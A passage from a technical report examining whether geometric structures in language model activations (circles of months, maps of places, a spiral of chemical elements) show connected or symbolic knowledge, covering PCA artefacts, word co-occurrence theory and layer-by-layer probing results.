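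*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) tries to derive logical operations from regions of activation space. Each attribute, such as "is a metal", has a direction in that space and a threshold that divides it in two. Recording which items fall on which side yields a lattice, a hierarchy of concepts in which any two have a "meet", covering the items that belong to both, and a "join", the narrowest concept that covers all the items in either. In tests on parts of WordNet, a database that arranges English word meanings in a hierarchy, many attributes divided the space cleanly, and the meets and joins gave sensible narrower and broader concepts.

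The meet behaves like "and", and the far side of each boundary could serve as "not", which makes the result the most direct link so far between the geometry of activations and symbolic form. But being able to compute a meet from a model's activations does not show that the model computes it. It is also not obvious where a supposition about calcium would fit in a hierarchy of concepts.

### Maps and sentences

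Philosophers have debated similar limits in ordinary maps. Camp (2018), in *Why Maps are Not Propositional*, argues that a map is not just a set of sentences in another notation. Simple maps are still systematic, since anyone who can draw the post office north of the park can also draw it south of the park. The curve of elements is systematic too, because swapping the positions of magnesium and calcium turns "magnesium is lighter than calcium" into its reverse. Systematicity is therefore not enough to show that a model's knowledge takes the form of sentences.

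Maps have trouble expressing what sentences express with logical words such as "somebody" and "or". A map can't show that somebody in a red shirt is carrying a gun without putting that person somewhere. Mapmakers can work around some limits by using stripes to mean "either forest or marsh", but then the "or" comes from the striped marking rather than from how the marks fit together. The arrangement of words affects what a sentence means, so "Bob loves Mary" differs from "Mary loves Bob". Sentences can also hold one clause inside another to any depth, while maps, in Camp's view, largely lack this nesting.

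Blank space can also be ambiguous. A missing marker on a published navigation map usually means that nothing is there, but on a sketch of the way to a party it may mean only that the host left out the petrol stations. Lei and Cooper's spiral has empty sectors in periods 2 and 3, and the shape alone can't show whether the model encodes that no elements belong there or has no information about them.

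Maps are better than sentences at staying consistent. Fifty elements on a line stand in 1,225 pairwise relations, and moving one element can change up to 49 of them at once. None of these relations has to be updated separately, because they are fully determined by the elements' positions. In a list of 1,225 sentences stating these relations, an editor could correct some of the 49 and overlook the rest. Camp confines the argument to physical maps, but adds that a computer or a brain could contain a map if changing the map's elements automatically produced the matching changes in what it represents.

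This kind of consistency does not require a map, though. A database that stored only the 50 atomic numbers and compared them on request would also update 49 comparisons after one correction. The consistency depends on whether the answers use a single stored value or many separate copies. If a model's related answers change together, that is evidence against separate copies, but it doesn't prove that the model stores a curve.

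### When resemblance counts as representation

So far, this report has taken the curve to be about the elements because researchers said it was. Philosophers usually base such a claim on structural correspondence, which means that internal states can be paired with things in the world so that relations among the states match relations among the things. For example, if activation A lies between activations B and C, then A's element comes between B's and C's.

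But such pairings are extremely easy to find. The mathematician Max Newman made this objection in 1928 against Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we know little more about the physical world than its structure. If we number 50 random activations from 1 to 50 and define "before" by those numbers, their order matches the order of the elements perfectly. The same method would match any of the other roughly 3 × 10⁶⁴ possible orders.

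Lei and Cooper's result is not trivial in this way, because they rebuilt each element from the others. But even a genuine correspondence counts as representation only if the system exploits it, as Williams (2025) explains in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* Williams uses an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, in which neurons differ slightly in colour and their shades happen to match the order of something in the outside world. The shades represent nothing, because nothing in the brain responds to them.

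A system exploits an internal structure when later processing responds to the relations in that structure, and the match between the structure and the world helps to explain why the system succeeds. The standard example is the rat hippocampus, where certain cells each fire in a particular place and cells for neighbouring places tend to fire together. Several models of navigation suggest that a rat uses this pattern to find short routes. If the pattern matched the surroundings less well, the rat would choose worse routes.

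It is always possible that a language model's internal structure matches the world only because it matches text that does. For example, a model might place "turquoise" near "navy" because people use the two words in similar contexts. The arrangement would then resemble that of real colours, but only its resemblance to word use would explain the model's success. Karkada and colleagues make this explanation more credible by deriving such structures directly from statistics on which words occur together.

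Which explanation is right depends partly on what counts as success, which Williams defines by how the model was trained. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, whether or not the text is true. Many models are then trained further, with people rewarding honest and helpful answers, which makes truth part of the task. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków but hardly anyone had heard, a model that still answered "Warsaw" would correctly predict the likely next word even though the answer was false.

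To separate the explanations, Williams proposes adjusting a model's activations to match the world more closely, separately adjusting them to match the statistics of text, and comparing the effects on its performance. This requires cases where the world and the text differ. For example, "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", the capital. Among the elements, iron and carbon would be a good choice, because they are 20 places apart in the periodic table but people often mention them together when writing about steel. If moving iron's activation towards its place in the table improved the model's answers about iron more than moving it towards carbon did, that would favour the explanation that the model knows the table.

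Williams concludes that text-only models could represent the real world in this sense, but that the existing evidence is only suggestive. In the intervention study closest to the proposal, researchers disturbed the match between a model's activations and real geography and found that its answers got worse. They did not run the same test on the match between the activations and text. Lei and Cooper's patching experiments also give some evidence that later layers respond to the structure, but they do not compare the periodic table with the ways people write about it.

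### Knowing and understanding

When Lei and Cooper say that models hold knowledge "not as isolated facts", they come close to a distinction that epistemologists draw between knowledge and understanding, which is separate from questions about symbols or representation. Jonathan Kvanvig, in *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* (2003), argues that a person can know any number of unrelated truths, but understands a subject only by grasping how its parts explain and support one another. For example, a student who has memorised 50 atomic numbers knows 50 truths, but begins to understand the periodic table on seeing that magnesium and calcium react alike because each has two outer electrons.

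Catherine Elgin, in *Understanding and the Facts* (2007), adds that an understanding must be usable, for instance in drawing new inferences, and that it can contain falsehoods. Dmitri Mendeleev, for example, wrongly believed that atomic weight determined the order of the elements, which actually depends on the number of protons. His periodic table still enabled him to predict the properties of gallium and germanium before anyone had discovered them. On this view, a model whose arrangement of the elements was slightly wrong might still understand more chemistry than one with a perfect list.

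Stephen Grimm, in *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge?* (2006), disputes that understanding and knowledge differ in kind. Understanding why magnesium and calcium react alike may just be knowing what their similarity depends on. If so, a student could memorise that fact too, and a lookup table could store it as another entry. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to recognise understanding by its content, but a smaller one for Elgin's point about use, because an entry that states a connection doesn't by itself enable anyone to apply it to a new case.

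The opposite worry is that connections are not enough, since a periodic table displays hundreds of them without understanding any. Kvanvig's account requires someone to grasp the connections, and plots of a language model's activations can't show whether it can grasp anything. It is more practical to ask what a model with connected knowledge could do that a store of separate facts could not.

### Four tests

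The natural baseline is a pure lookup memory, which computer scientists call an associative memory. It stores a list of separate facts and has no rules for deriving others. Four tests should distinguish it from more connected forms of storage.

**Relational structure** means that the positions of some items help predict the position of another. A lookup memory has no such structure, but a number code for its answers can imitate it, so researchers have to rule out this imitation.

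**Use in computation** means that moving an activation within the structure changes the output as the structure predicts. Replacing one element's whole activation with another's is not enough to show this, because a lookup memory would also change its answer if given a different key. A better test is to rebuild the activation from other items and ask the model more than one question about it.

**Consistent update** means that after one fact changes, the facts that depend on it change too, while unrelated facts stay the same. In a lookup memory, correcting tin's atomic number would not correct its number of protons.

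**Recombination** means handling familiar parts in arrangements absent from training. A lookup memory has no entry for a new arrangement, so it cannot answer. Reversing a familiar statement is a fairly easy test, and a map can pass it too. Negation and supposition are harder tests and give better evidence of symbolic form.

Maps and sentences would do well on different tests, as the table shows.

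| Test | Pure lookup memory | Map | Sentences with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational structure | None | Present in the positions | Stated in words, perhaps absent from the positions |
| Use in computation | Changes only when one stored item replaces another | Follows position | Follows parts and their roles |
| Consistent update | Only the edited entry changes | All relations that depend on position change together | Changes spread only if the system applies its rules |
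| Recombination | Fails without an entry | New arrangements, but little negation or supposition | New arrangements, including negation and supposition |

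## Shapes found for other concepts, and why text produces them

Relational structure is the easiest of the four tests, and many concepts besides the chemical elements seem to pass it. Researchers have found orderly shapes for times, places, numbers, colours and tastes in models from several companies. A theory published in 2026 derives many of these shapes from counts of which words appear together, which helps to settle how much we can infer from a shape about what a model knows.

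### A catalogue of shapes

In 2024, Engels and colleagues found circles of weekdays and months without searching for any particular concept. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. They grouped entries that pointed in similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and plotted the results with PCA. In GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, some groups formed circles of weekdays, months or twentieth-century years. Weekdays and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B.

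They then tested whether a shape needed two dimensions. Latitude and longitude would fail this test because they vary more or less independently, so a model could store them as two separate features. Dog breeds would also fail because a dog has only one breed, so the breed features never occur together. The weekday circle was harder to split in either of these ways than the typical group of dictionary entries.

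In the same year, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* that linear probes could recover the approximate coordinates of places from Llama 2's activations, along with dates for historical figures, artworks and news headlines.

Later studies found shapes for more concepts. Bhalla and colleagues applied PCA to layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and found curved shapes for age and temperature, and a bowl-shaped surface for colour on which hue runs in a circle. *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* measured the angle between every pair of activations and mapped the results with multidimensional scaling, which places points on a page so that their distances match the measurements as closely as possible. It then compared these maps with maps based on human similarity judgments. Colours formed a ring and musical pitches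 an arc. For tastes, the overall layout resembled the human one, but the individual distances agreed less well. According to the study, such a resemblance is not evidence of human-like perception.

| Concept | Shape | Model | Method | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays and months | Circle | GPT-2, Mistral 7B | Sparse autoencoder, then PCA | Engels and colleagues |
| Places worldwide | Latitude and longitude | Llama 2 | Linear probe | Gurnee and Tegmark |
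| Whole numbers | Helix | Three models of 6 to 8 billion parameters | Fitted curve | *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* |
| Years 1700 to 2020 | Open curve with ripples | Gemma 2 2B | PCA | Karkada and colleagues |
| US states | Curved sheet | Gemma 2 2B | PCA | Karkada and colleagues |
| Colour | Bowl with a circle of hues | Llama 3.1 8B | PCA | Bhalla and colleagues |
| Colour, pitch, taste | Ring, arc, rough map | Llama 3 8B, Qwen 3 4B, Gemma 7B | Multidimensional scaling | *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains* |

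### Curves that PCA draws from any smooth order

The circle of twentieth-century years is puzzling, because 1999 does not lead back to 1900 as December leads back to January. PCA itself may be responsible. Suppose a model has vectors of length 1 for childhood, youth, middle age and old age. Their similarity, measured by the inner product, is 0.4 for consecutive stages, 0.1 for stages two apart, and 0 for childhood and old age. Nothing about this sequence is circular, but here is where the first two principal components put the four stages:

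| Stage | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| Childhood | −0.67 | 0.42 |
| Youth | −0.36 | −0.42 |
| Middle age | 0.36 | −0.42 |
| Old age | 0.67 | 0.42 |

The first component rises steadily through life. The second is high at both ends and low in the middle, so the line bends into a horseshoe. With a hundred years instead of four stages, a reader could easily mistake the horseshoe for a circle with a small gap.

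Neuroscientists have the same problem with brain recordings. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses a paper by Shinn on how PCA can mislead people who trust the most intuitive reading of a plot. Shinn calls one misleading pattern "phantom oscillations", waves that appear in the components although the data contain none. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) describes their signature, in which each component has its own frequency and the slower waves account for more of the variation. Any quantity that changes smoothly over time or space can produce them.

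One control is to measure distances in the full activations instead of on the plot. In the example, childhood is 1.10 from youth but 1.41 from old age, so the stages don't form a closed loop. Gupta and colleagues similarly used all the dimensions to find the shortest closed route through the average activations for the seven days of the week, and it followed the calendar. There are 360 possible routes, so a match by chance would be unlikely.

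Another control is to look for patterns that smoothness could not produce. *From Neurons to Neutrons* studied a network that was trained on nuclear data and learned a vector for each number of protons. The first two components separated even numbers from odd ones. A smooth ordering would put 12 next to 13, so the split must reflect something else the network learned about nuclei.

PCA also picks up differences unrelated to the concept. Google's open model Gemma 2 2B processes numbers digit by digit, and Karkada and colleagues found that this made its activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935 similar. When they plotted US states, the largest component mostly separated two-token names, such as New York and West Virginia, from the rest, so they left it out.

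Small movements along a curve are also easy to overinterpret. Engels and colleagues noticed that phrases such as "early morning" shifted a weekday's activation slightly towards the day before, as if the ring represented time continuously. When Gupta and colleagues repeated the test with 22 clock times, the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring weekdays were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Almost all the information about clock time lay in a direction nearly at right angles to the ring.

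### Probes that read countries instead of coordinates

A linear probe can mislead even when it passes the control with random labels. That control detects overfitting, but it doesn't detect whether the probe is predicting the property from something correlated with it, which is a particular risk with places.

To measure that risk, Barenholtz (2026) repeated Gurnee and Tegmark's analysis in *World Properties without World Models* using static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that appear near it. A place name's vector is the average of its words' vectors, so places with the same name get the same vector. To distinguish them, Barenholtz also used vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, each about a single place or person. The table covers the roughly 6,000 places and 4,700 historical figures in the test set that have an article vector.

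| Vectors | R², latitude / longitude | Median error | R², year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

The article vectors do about as well as Pythia, an open research model, on the R² for places, and nearly match Llama 2 on years of death. Their typical error for places is twice Pythia's, though, so they are less precise than the similar R² suggests. They also have two advantages: ambiguous names such as Paris are already resolved, and the vectors come from Wikipedia, the source of the test data.

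Some of the clues are indirect. The vectors for eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and those for western places were closer to the names of American universities. A probe can combine many such clues to estimate longitude well, even if no text stated a coordinate.

Most of the score also depends on knowing the country. Always guessing the average position of the country's places would give an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, which is better than Llama 2. For year of death, knowing only the century gives an R² that rounds to 1.00. Within countries, the correlation between Llama 2's predicted and true latitudes was only 0.36. A model could therefore store "Lyon is in France" and "Osaka is in Japan" as separate facts, with an arbitrary vector for each country, and a probe fitted on other French and Japanese cities would still put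 Lyon and Osaka in roughly the right places.

To test whether the vectors encode a map or only a list of countries, Barenholtz fitted linear probes with one continent left out at a time. For every set of vectors, the probe located places on the missing continent less accurately than a constant guess at that continent's average position. This is evidence against a flat map but not against a curved one, because a linear probe fitted to one part of a curved sheet may be badly wrong on the rest.

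### From word counts to vectors

Barenholtz's results suggest that word statistics carry much of the information that probes find. Karkada and colleagues explain why it takes the form of circles, curves and sheets. They begin with P(i, j), the probability that words i and j appear near each other, which in their experiments means within 16 words. If two words are unrelated, this is simply the product of their separate frequencies, P(i)P(j). Their normalised co-occurrence measures the departure from that product:

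M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)].

The co-occurrence measure is 0 for unrelated words and −2 for words that never appear together, and it cannot exceed 2. It is 0.4 for a pair that appears together 1.5 times as often as expected by chance.

Word2vec, a method from 2013, learns a vector for each word from these statistics alone. In an earlier paper, some of the same researchers showed that training makes the inner product of two word vectors approximately match the entry for that pair in M. The vectors have far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has words, so they cannot match every entry. The best approximation keeps the leading eigenvectors of M.

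An eigenvector is a pattern of numbers, one for each word, that multiplication by M only rescales. The scaling factor is its eigenvalue, λ. If φ(i) is word i's value in the pattern, the word's coordinate along the corresponding axis is

w(i) = φ(i) √|λ|.

Patterns with large eigenvalues therefore spread the words furthest apart, and these are the patterns that a PCA plot displays.

In M, the months of the year have a regularity that Karkada and colleagues call translation symmetry. The association between two months depends only on the interval between them, so January and March are about as strongly associated as June and August. In English Wikipedia, the association fell roughly exponentially as the interval grew.

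### Four seasons on a circle

The four seasons show why this symmetry produces a circle. Suppose each season has an association of 1 with itself, 0.4 with its neighbours and 0.1 with its opposite. By the formula above, neighbouring seasons appear together 1.5 times as often as they would by chance, and opposite seasons about 1.1 times as often.

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
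| Winter | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Spring | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Summer | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Autumn | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

When the matrix multiplies the pattern (1, 0, −1, 0), which contrasts winter with summer, winter's row gives 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, spring's gives 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, summer's gives −0.9 and autumn's gives 0. The result is 0.9 times the original pattern, so the pattern is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.9. Every season has the same relation to its neighbours, so the pattern shifted by one season, (0, 1, 0, −1), has the same eigenvalue.

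The other two eigenvectors are (1, 1, 1, 1), with eigenvalue 1.9, and (1, −1, 1, −1), with eigenvalue 0.3. PCA removes the first by subtracting the average from every vector, so the two largest remaining eigenvalues are both 0.9. Scaling their eigenvectors to length 1 and multiplying by √0.9 puts winter at (0.67, 0), spring at (0, 0.67), summer at (−0.67, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.67). These four points lie on a circle.

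The smaller pattern adds a third dimension, in which winter and summer rise by 0.27 and spring and autumn fall by the same amount. This bends the ring into a saddle. Karkada and colleagues found the same bend in the month vectors.

The two leading patterns are a cosine and a sine, each sampled at four points. Waves appear for any number of evenly spaced items on a loop. Let C(d) be the association between items d steps apart, and try the pattern cos(ki), where i is the item's position and k the angle covered by each step. Multiplying by M gives

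Σ C(d) cos(k(i + d)) = cos(ki) Σ C(d) cos(kd) − sin(ki) Σ C(d) sin(kd),

with every sum taken over d. The last sum is zero, because the association is the same forwards and backwards while the sine changes sign. That leaves the original cosine, multiplied by the eigenvalue Σ C(d) cos(kd). For the seasons, k is 90 degrees, and the sum is 1 + 0 − 0.1 + 0 = 0.9. When association falls smoothly with distance, the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues, so the first two components show one cycle of the calendar.

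Years form an open sequence rather than a loop, but the mathematics is similar. The four stages of life, for example, have the same associations as the seasons, except that the two ends do not join. The principal components for years are also waves, with frequencies that depend on where the sequence starts and stops, and together they trace an open curve with ripples. The predicted curve of years is therefore essentially the same as phantom oscillations. The model does represent nearby years with similar vectors, and PCA turns that similarity into waves.

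*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of how a language model counts the characters in a line of text, gives a related explanation for the ripples. Suppose each of 150 counts has a vector that is similar to those of neighbouring counts and at right angles to the rest. Such vectors fit easily in 150 dimensions, but compressing them into a few dimensions makes the similarity negative for more distant counts and positive again for counts still farther away.

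Karkada and colleagues tested their predictions on word vectors built from 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia and on Gemma 2 2B. The predicted shapes for months and years matched both well. The curve of years in the word vectors had kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles discuss the wars that those years don't follow the general pattern. For the 48 contiguous US states, Karkada and colleagues assumed that the association between two states depends only on the distance between them, and the predicted large-scale patterns resembled those in the word vectors and in Gemma.

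The theory also explains why linear probes succeed. A weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, so a probe can recover a year from vectors that contain only sines and cosines. Halving the squared error takes about twice as many components for items along a line, and about four times as many for places on a map. If word counts have this symmetry, we should therefore expect linear probes to recover years or coordinates accurately.

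Karkada and colleagues proved their results only for word embeddings, and language models are much more complicated. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averages attention in real language models over a large body of text and finds that the result correlates strongly with co-occurrence. This suggests that attention tends to mix information between words that often appear together, which may partly explain why the word-embedding theory works as well as it does for language models.

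### Removing every pair of months

The circle does not depend only on how often months appear near one another. Karkada and colleagues set every month–month entry in M to zero, as though months appeared together only as often as chance predicts, and computed new vectors of 1,000 numbers each. They left May out when finding the plane of the circle, because "may" is also a verb. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the similarities between their new vectors closely matched the deleted associations.

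The missing information came from other words. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" appears more often near "August". Two months that appear near similar words get similar vectors, even if the months never appear together.

The seasons, for example, still lie on a circle in the same order if all 16 associations among them are set to 0 and four words are added: snow, blossom, beach and harvest. Each word has an association of 1 with its own season, 0.4 with the neighbouring seasons and 0.1 with the opposite one, and the four words have the same associations among themselves. The leading eigenvectors after the constant one are again a cosine and a sine, now with eigenvalue 1.46. The seasons' circle shrinks from a radius of 0.67 to 0.45.

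The real experiment deleted 144 of the matrix's 625 million entries. Thousands of other words vary with the time of year, so the yearly wave remains one of the strongest patterns in the matrix. The result depends on compression. In the theory, vectors with as many dimensions as there are words could reproduce the deleted entries as zeros, but shorter vectors can keep only the strongest patterns, which place January near February.

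Karkada and colleagues also checked which words were responsible. Still without month–month counts, they recovered the order of the months using only the 12 months and 10 strongly seasonal words. The error fell as they added more seasonal words, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of their number. The number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not enough to recover the order, which counts against the suspicion that a number code lies behind such shapes, at least for the months.

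### Hierarchies and the periodic table

The same reasoning applies to categories. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, found that the tendency of two words to appear together falls roughly exponentially with their distance in the WordNet hierarchy. They proved that, given this pattern, the leading eigenvectors separate broad categories first and finer ones later.

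In an example of this with the same numbers as before, flowers, trees, birds and fish each have an association of 1 with themselves, 0.4 with the other member of their kingdom, and 0.1 with each member of the other kingdom. The pattern that contrasts plants with animals has eigenvalue 1.2. The patterns that contrast flowers with trees and birds with fish each have eigenvalue 0.6.

| Items | Arrangement | Eigenvalues after centring | Shape |
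|---|---|---|---|
| Four seasons | Loop | 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 | Circle |
| Four stages of life | Line | 1.16, 0.70, 0.44 | Horseshoe |
| Flowers, trees, birds, fish | Tree | 1.2, 0.6, 0.6 | Two clusters, each split in two |

Nava and Wyart tested up to 5,000 trees of 15 words for each starting word, such as "organism" or "cognition". They compared the predicted eigenvectors with those of two sets of word vectors: word2vec's and the ones Gemma 2B uses to score possible next words. Both sets matched the predictions much better than they did with the words shuffled.

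An earlier study by Park and colleagues found that the difference between a concept and its parent category is nearly at right angles to the parent. Nava and Wyart's model of word counts produces nearly the same right angles. This also weakens the argument that the angles are a design that lets a model turn a bird into a fish without changing the fact that it is an animal, because the word-count model has no such purpose.

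The periodic table orders the elements and groups them into families, so text that often mentions sodium with potassium, or iron with cobalt, could produce an arrangement that reflects both. Evidence of this came well before Lei and Cooper's spiral. In *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature* (2019), Tshitoyan and colleagues trained word2vec on about three million scientific abstracts. When they plotted the vectors for the element names with t-SNE, chemically similar elements clustered together and the overall layout resembled the periodic table.

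Nobody had given the program a periodic table or any rules of chemistry, so a similar arrangement in Llama, which was trained on far more text, is not surprising. Researchers could use Barenholtz's approach to measure how much of the spiral comes from text statistics, by fitting Lei and Cooper's map to static vectors for the same 50 elements. This could not replace Lei and Cooper's patching experiment, because static vectors have no later layers to turn them into an answer.

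### Shallow statistics, pooled from many sources

These results give reason to doubt that an orderly shape is enough to show understanding. Static vectors reproduce the circle of months and much of the evidence from probes for maps and timelines, and a table of word counts with a standard compression method can produce the same circle. The theory gives even less support to the claim that the shapes are symbolic, since it involves numbers and weighted sums, with no parts that the system combines by rule.

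The month ablation is nevertheless evidence against a pure list of isolated facts. Although no count in the table linked one month to another, the vectors still captured the order of the months, recovering the relation between January and February from their shared associations with words such as "ski". Lei and Cooper had this kind of inference in mind when they argued that organised knowledge could reveal properties that no text has stated. However, the inference needs only a very simple mechanism, and it shows only that the vectors combine evidence.

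Both readings can be right, because "not isolated facts" is a much weaker claim than "symbolic knowledge". The weaker claim is already true of word2vec, at least for the names of months. For language models, it means that related words do not get arbitrary vectors, which we would expect from the theory for any model that compresses text.

Language models appear to contain more than pairwise word counts. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, compared 23 models from six families, using about 300 words placed in the same set of prompts. They recorded which words had similar activations in each model, then measured how well these patterns agreed across models. The language models' patterns agreed with one another much more than with those of word2vec or GloVe, and the gap widened in later layers. Scrambling the prompts greatly reduced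 the agreement. Hu and colleagues conclude that the models share a structure that depends on context and can't be reduced to co-occurrence.

Static vectors are a weak summary of text, so some of the extra agreement may come from richer statistics, such as which words follow a whole phrase. But context also changes the shapes. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma only the word "May", the word's activation stayed away from the circle of months at every layer. With the prompt "The month of the year is May", the activation moved towards its place on the circle from layer to layer, which a static vector cannot do.

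## How the structure changes from layer to layer

Activations move as they pass through the layers, as Gemma's activation for "May" does, so a shape found at one depth may be missing at another. This complicates Lei and Cooper's claim that manifolds intertwine meaning across layers. Their experiments suggest a testable version of the "intertwine" metaphor. An element's properties are intertwined at a layer if a probe can read several of them from a single activation and a simple map turns the activations for one property into those for another. Repeating these measurements at every layer shows how the connection changes with depth.

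Their t-SNE plots of Llama 3.1 70B's activations on prompts about atomic numbers give a first impression of the changes. At layer 1, the activations clustered by wording, with all 50 elements together for each phrasing. At layer 50, they clustered by element. At layer 80, the last layer before the model printed an atomic number, each element still had its own cluster and the atomic numbers ran in order along a line, but the groups and chemical categories had become less coherent.

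### Approximate values first, exact labels later

Lei and Cooper fitted linear probes at every layer of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B. Some probes predicted a number, such as an element's atomic mass, and others predicted a label, such as which of the periodic table's 18 groups the element belongs to.

In the middle layers, the probes predicted numerical properties well, sometimes better than in the final layers. They also separated broad categories, such as metals and non-metals, about as well as in the final layers. They predicted exact labels less accurately in the middle layers, where accuracy was about 0.7 for the period and 0.6 for the group, than in the last layers, where both reached about 1.0. Always guessing the most common label in the sample would score 0.36 for the period and 0.10 for the group, so the middle layers already contain a good deal of information about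 both. At layer 40 of the 70B model, most of the wrong labels were close to the right ones.

Lei and Cooper describe this as a change from continuous structure to sharper categories, but the same continuous structure with less noise could also produce sharper categories. Suppose a probe predicts periods with normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. Rounding its predictions would give the right period only 68% of the time, although R² would be 0.81. If the standard deviation fell to 0.2, rounding would give the right period 99% of the time.

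The late layers may also reflect the token the model is about to print. Group accuracy was below 0.4 in Llama 2 7B but above 0.8 in Llama 3.1 8B, even though probes that predicted the group as a number did about equally well on both models. Lei and Cooper suggest that tokenization explains the difference. Llama 2 splits 12 into 1 and 2, so at the end of the prompt it has to predict only the first digit. Of the 50 elements, 32 belong to groups whose numbers begin with 1, and a probe that could read only the first digit would score at most 0.46. The exact labels in the final layers of Llama 3.1 thus seem to depend partly on its having a single token for each group number, which has nothing to do with chemistry.

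### Properties the prompt did not ask for

Lei and Cooper next looked for properties that the prompt had not requested. For each target property, such as an element's group, they fitted separate probes to three sets of activations. The first came from the end of prompts that asked for the target, the second from the end of prompts that asked for a different property, and the third from the element's own token, before the prompt had mentioned any property.

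About halfway through the models, prompts about a different property gave higher R² than the element alone. Beyond 60% of the depth, prompts about the target property gave the highest R², followed by the element alone and then prompts about a different property. The gap between target prompts and different-property prompts widened towards the end. This trend was statistically significant in 14 of 15 tests, which covered five properties in each of the three models. The median Mann–Kendall τ was 0.77, which means that the deeper layer had the larger gap in almost nine out of ten pairs of layers.

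Lei and Cooper found a weaker trend when they changed only the wording. After "The atomic number of Al is", the next token should be a number, but after "What is the atomic number of Al?" it is usually "The". From 60% of the depth onwards, the probes did worse on questions than on unfinished statements, and the gap widened with depth. This trend was significant in 12 of 15 tests, with a median τ of 0.55, and the gap widened more slowly in the larger models. This also suggests that the end of the prompt increasingly reflects the next token.

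The analysis corrects for running 15 tests, but the standard Mann–Kendall test also assumes independent measurements. Each layer starts from the previous layer's activations, so neighbouring scores are not independent. The direction of the trends is credible, given how many of the tests agree, but their significance is probably overstated.

The advantage of prompts about a different property is the best evidence here for intertwining, because it suggests that asking for one property also retrieves others. Lei and Cooper attribute it to overlap between related properties. However, the element's own token comes before any words about chemistry. "In", "As" and "He" are ordinary English words as well as symbols for indium, arsenic and helium, and "Al" is also a first name. Any mention of chemistry could help the model read the token as an element, just as "The month of the year is" helps it read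 "May" as a month. Testing a prompt that mentions chemistry but no particular property, such as "The chemical element with the symbol In", would separate the two explanations.

The choice of properties also matters. Over the first 50 elements, a linear fit from atomic number to period has an R² of 0.89, so a probe that finds the period in a prompt about atomic number adds very little new information. For group, the R² is only 0.002. Lei and Cooper sensibly guarded against this problem by using six pairs of properties without a direct linear relationship.

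### Recognising an element or placing it

An element's identity determines its group and period. A probe that can identify aluminium can therefore output group 13 and period 3 even if the activation contains nothing about groups or periods. Whether the probing results rule this out depends on how Lei and Cooper divided their data. They used five-fold cross-validation, fitting a probe on four fifths of the data, testing it on the remaining fifth, and repeating this for each fifth. They do not state in the article whether they divided the data by element or by prompt.

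If the prompts were divided at random, about eight of the other ten aluminium prompts would be in the fitting data whenever one was in the test data. All eleven lie close together in the middle layers, so the probe could learn which label belongs to their cluster even if the labels were meaningless. If the prompts were divided by element instead, the fitting data would contain no aluminium prompts when aluminium was tested. The probe could then correctly assign aluminium to group 13 only if aluminium's activations resembled those of boron, gallium and indium, which belong to the same group.

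| What the activations contain | Test on new prompts | Test on new elements |
|---|---|---|
| An arbitrary vector for each element | Probe succeeds | Probe fails |
| A code for the number the model will print | Probe succeeds | Probe succeeds |
| A position that reflects chemical relations | Probe succeeds | Probe succeeds |

The scores give conflicting evidence about how Lei and Cooper split the data. If they had split it by prompt, the probes should have identified nearly every group and period in the middle layers, because each element has its own cluster there. Accuracies of 0.6 and 0.7 therefore suggest that they held out whole elements, although a strong penalty on large weights could also have kept the probes from separating neighbouring clusters.

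The scores near 1.0 in the final layers suggest the opposite. Each of groups 3 to 12 has only two members in the sample, such as titanium and zirconium in group 4. If both fell in the same fifth, the probe would have no example of group 4 to learn from. Dividing the sample randomly by element would cause this often enough to limit group accuracy to about 0.93 on average, so a score near 1.0 would require a lucky or deliberately balanced division.

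The regression results include a random baseline. It can reveal that a probe is recognising elements, but only if all the prompts for one element share the same random label. If every prompt gets its own label, the baseline will fail under either division of the data. Rerunning the probes with whole elements held out would show whether they depend on recognising elements. Even then, the table shows that a number code could explain success on the property that the prompt requests. Aluminium and gallium both have the answer 13, so their activations would become alike as the model prepared to output it, which makes properties that the prompt does not request a better test.

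### Maps from one property to another

In the last of these experiments, Lei and Cooper fitted a linear map from the activations for one property to those for another, for example from "the atomic number of Mg" to "the group of Mg". They reduced each activation to 20 numbers with PCA and used a single phrasing. Each element therefore appears only once in the data, so cross-validation tests the map on elements that were not used to fit it.

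The maps worked well in the early layers, less well after that, better again in the middle and worse towards the end. Lei and Cooper discount the early scores because the prompts share most of their words. They take the peak in the middle as evidence that the model connects the properties.

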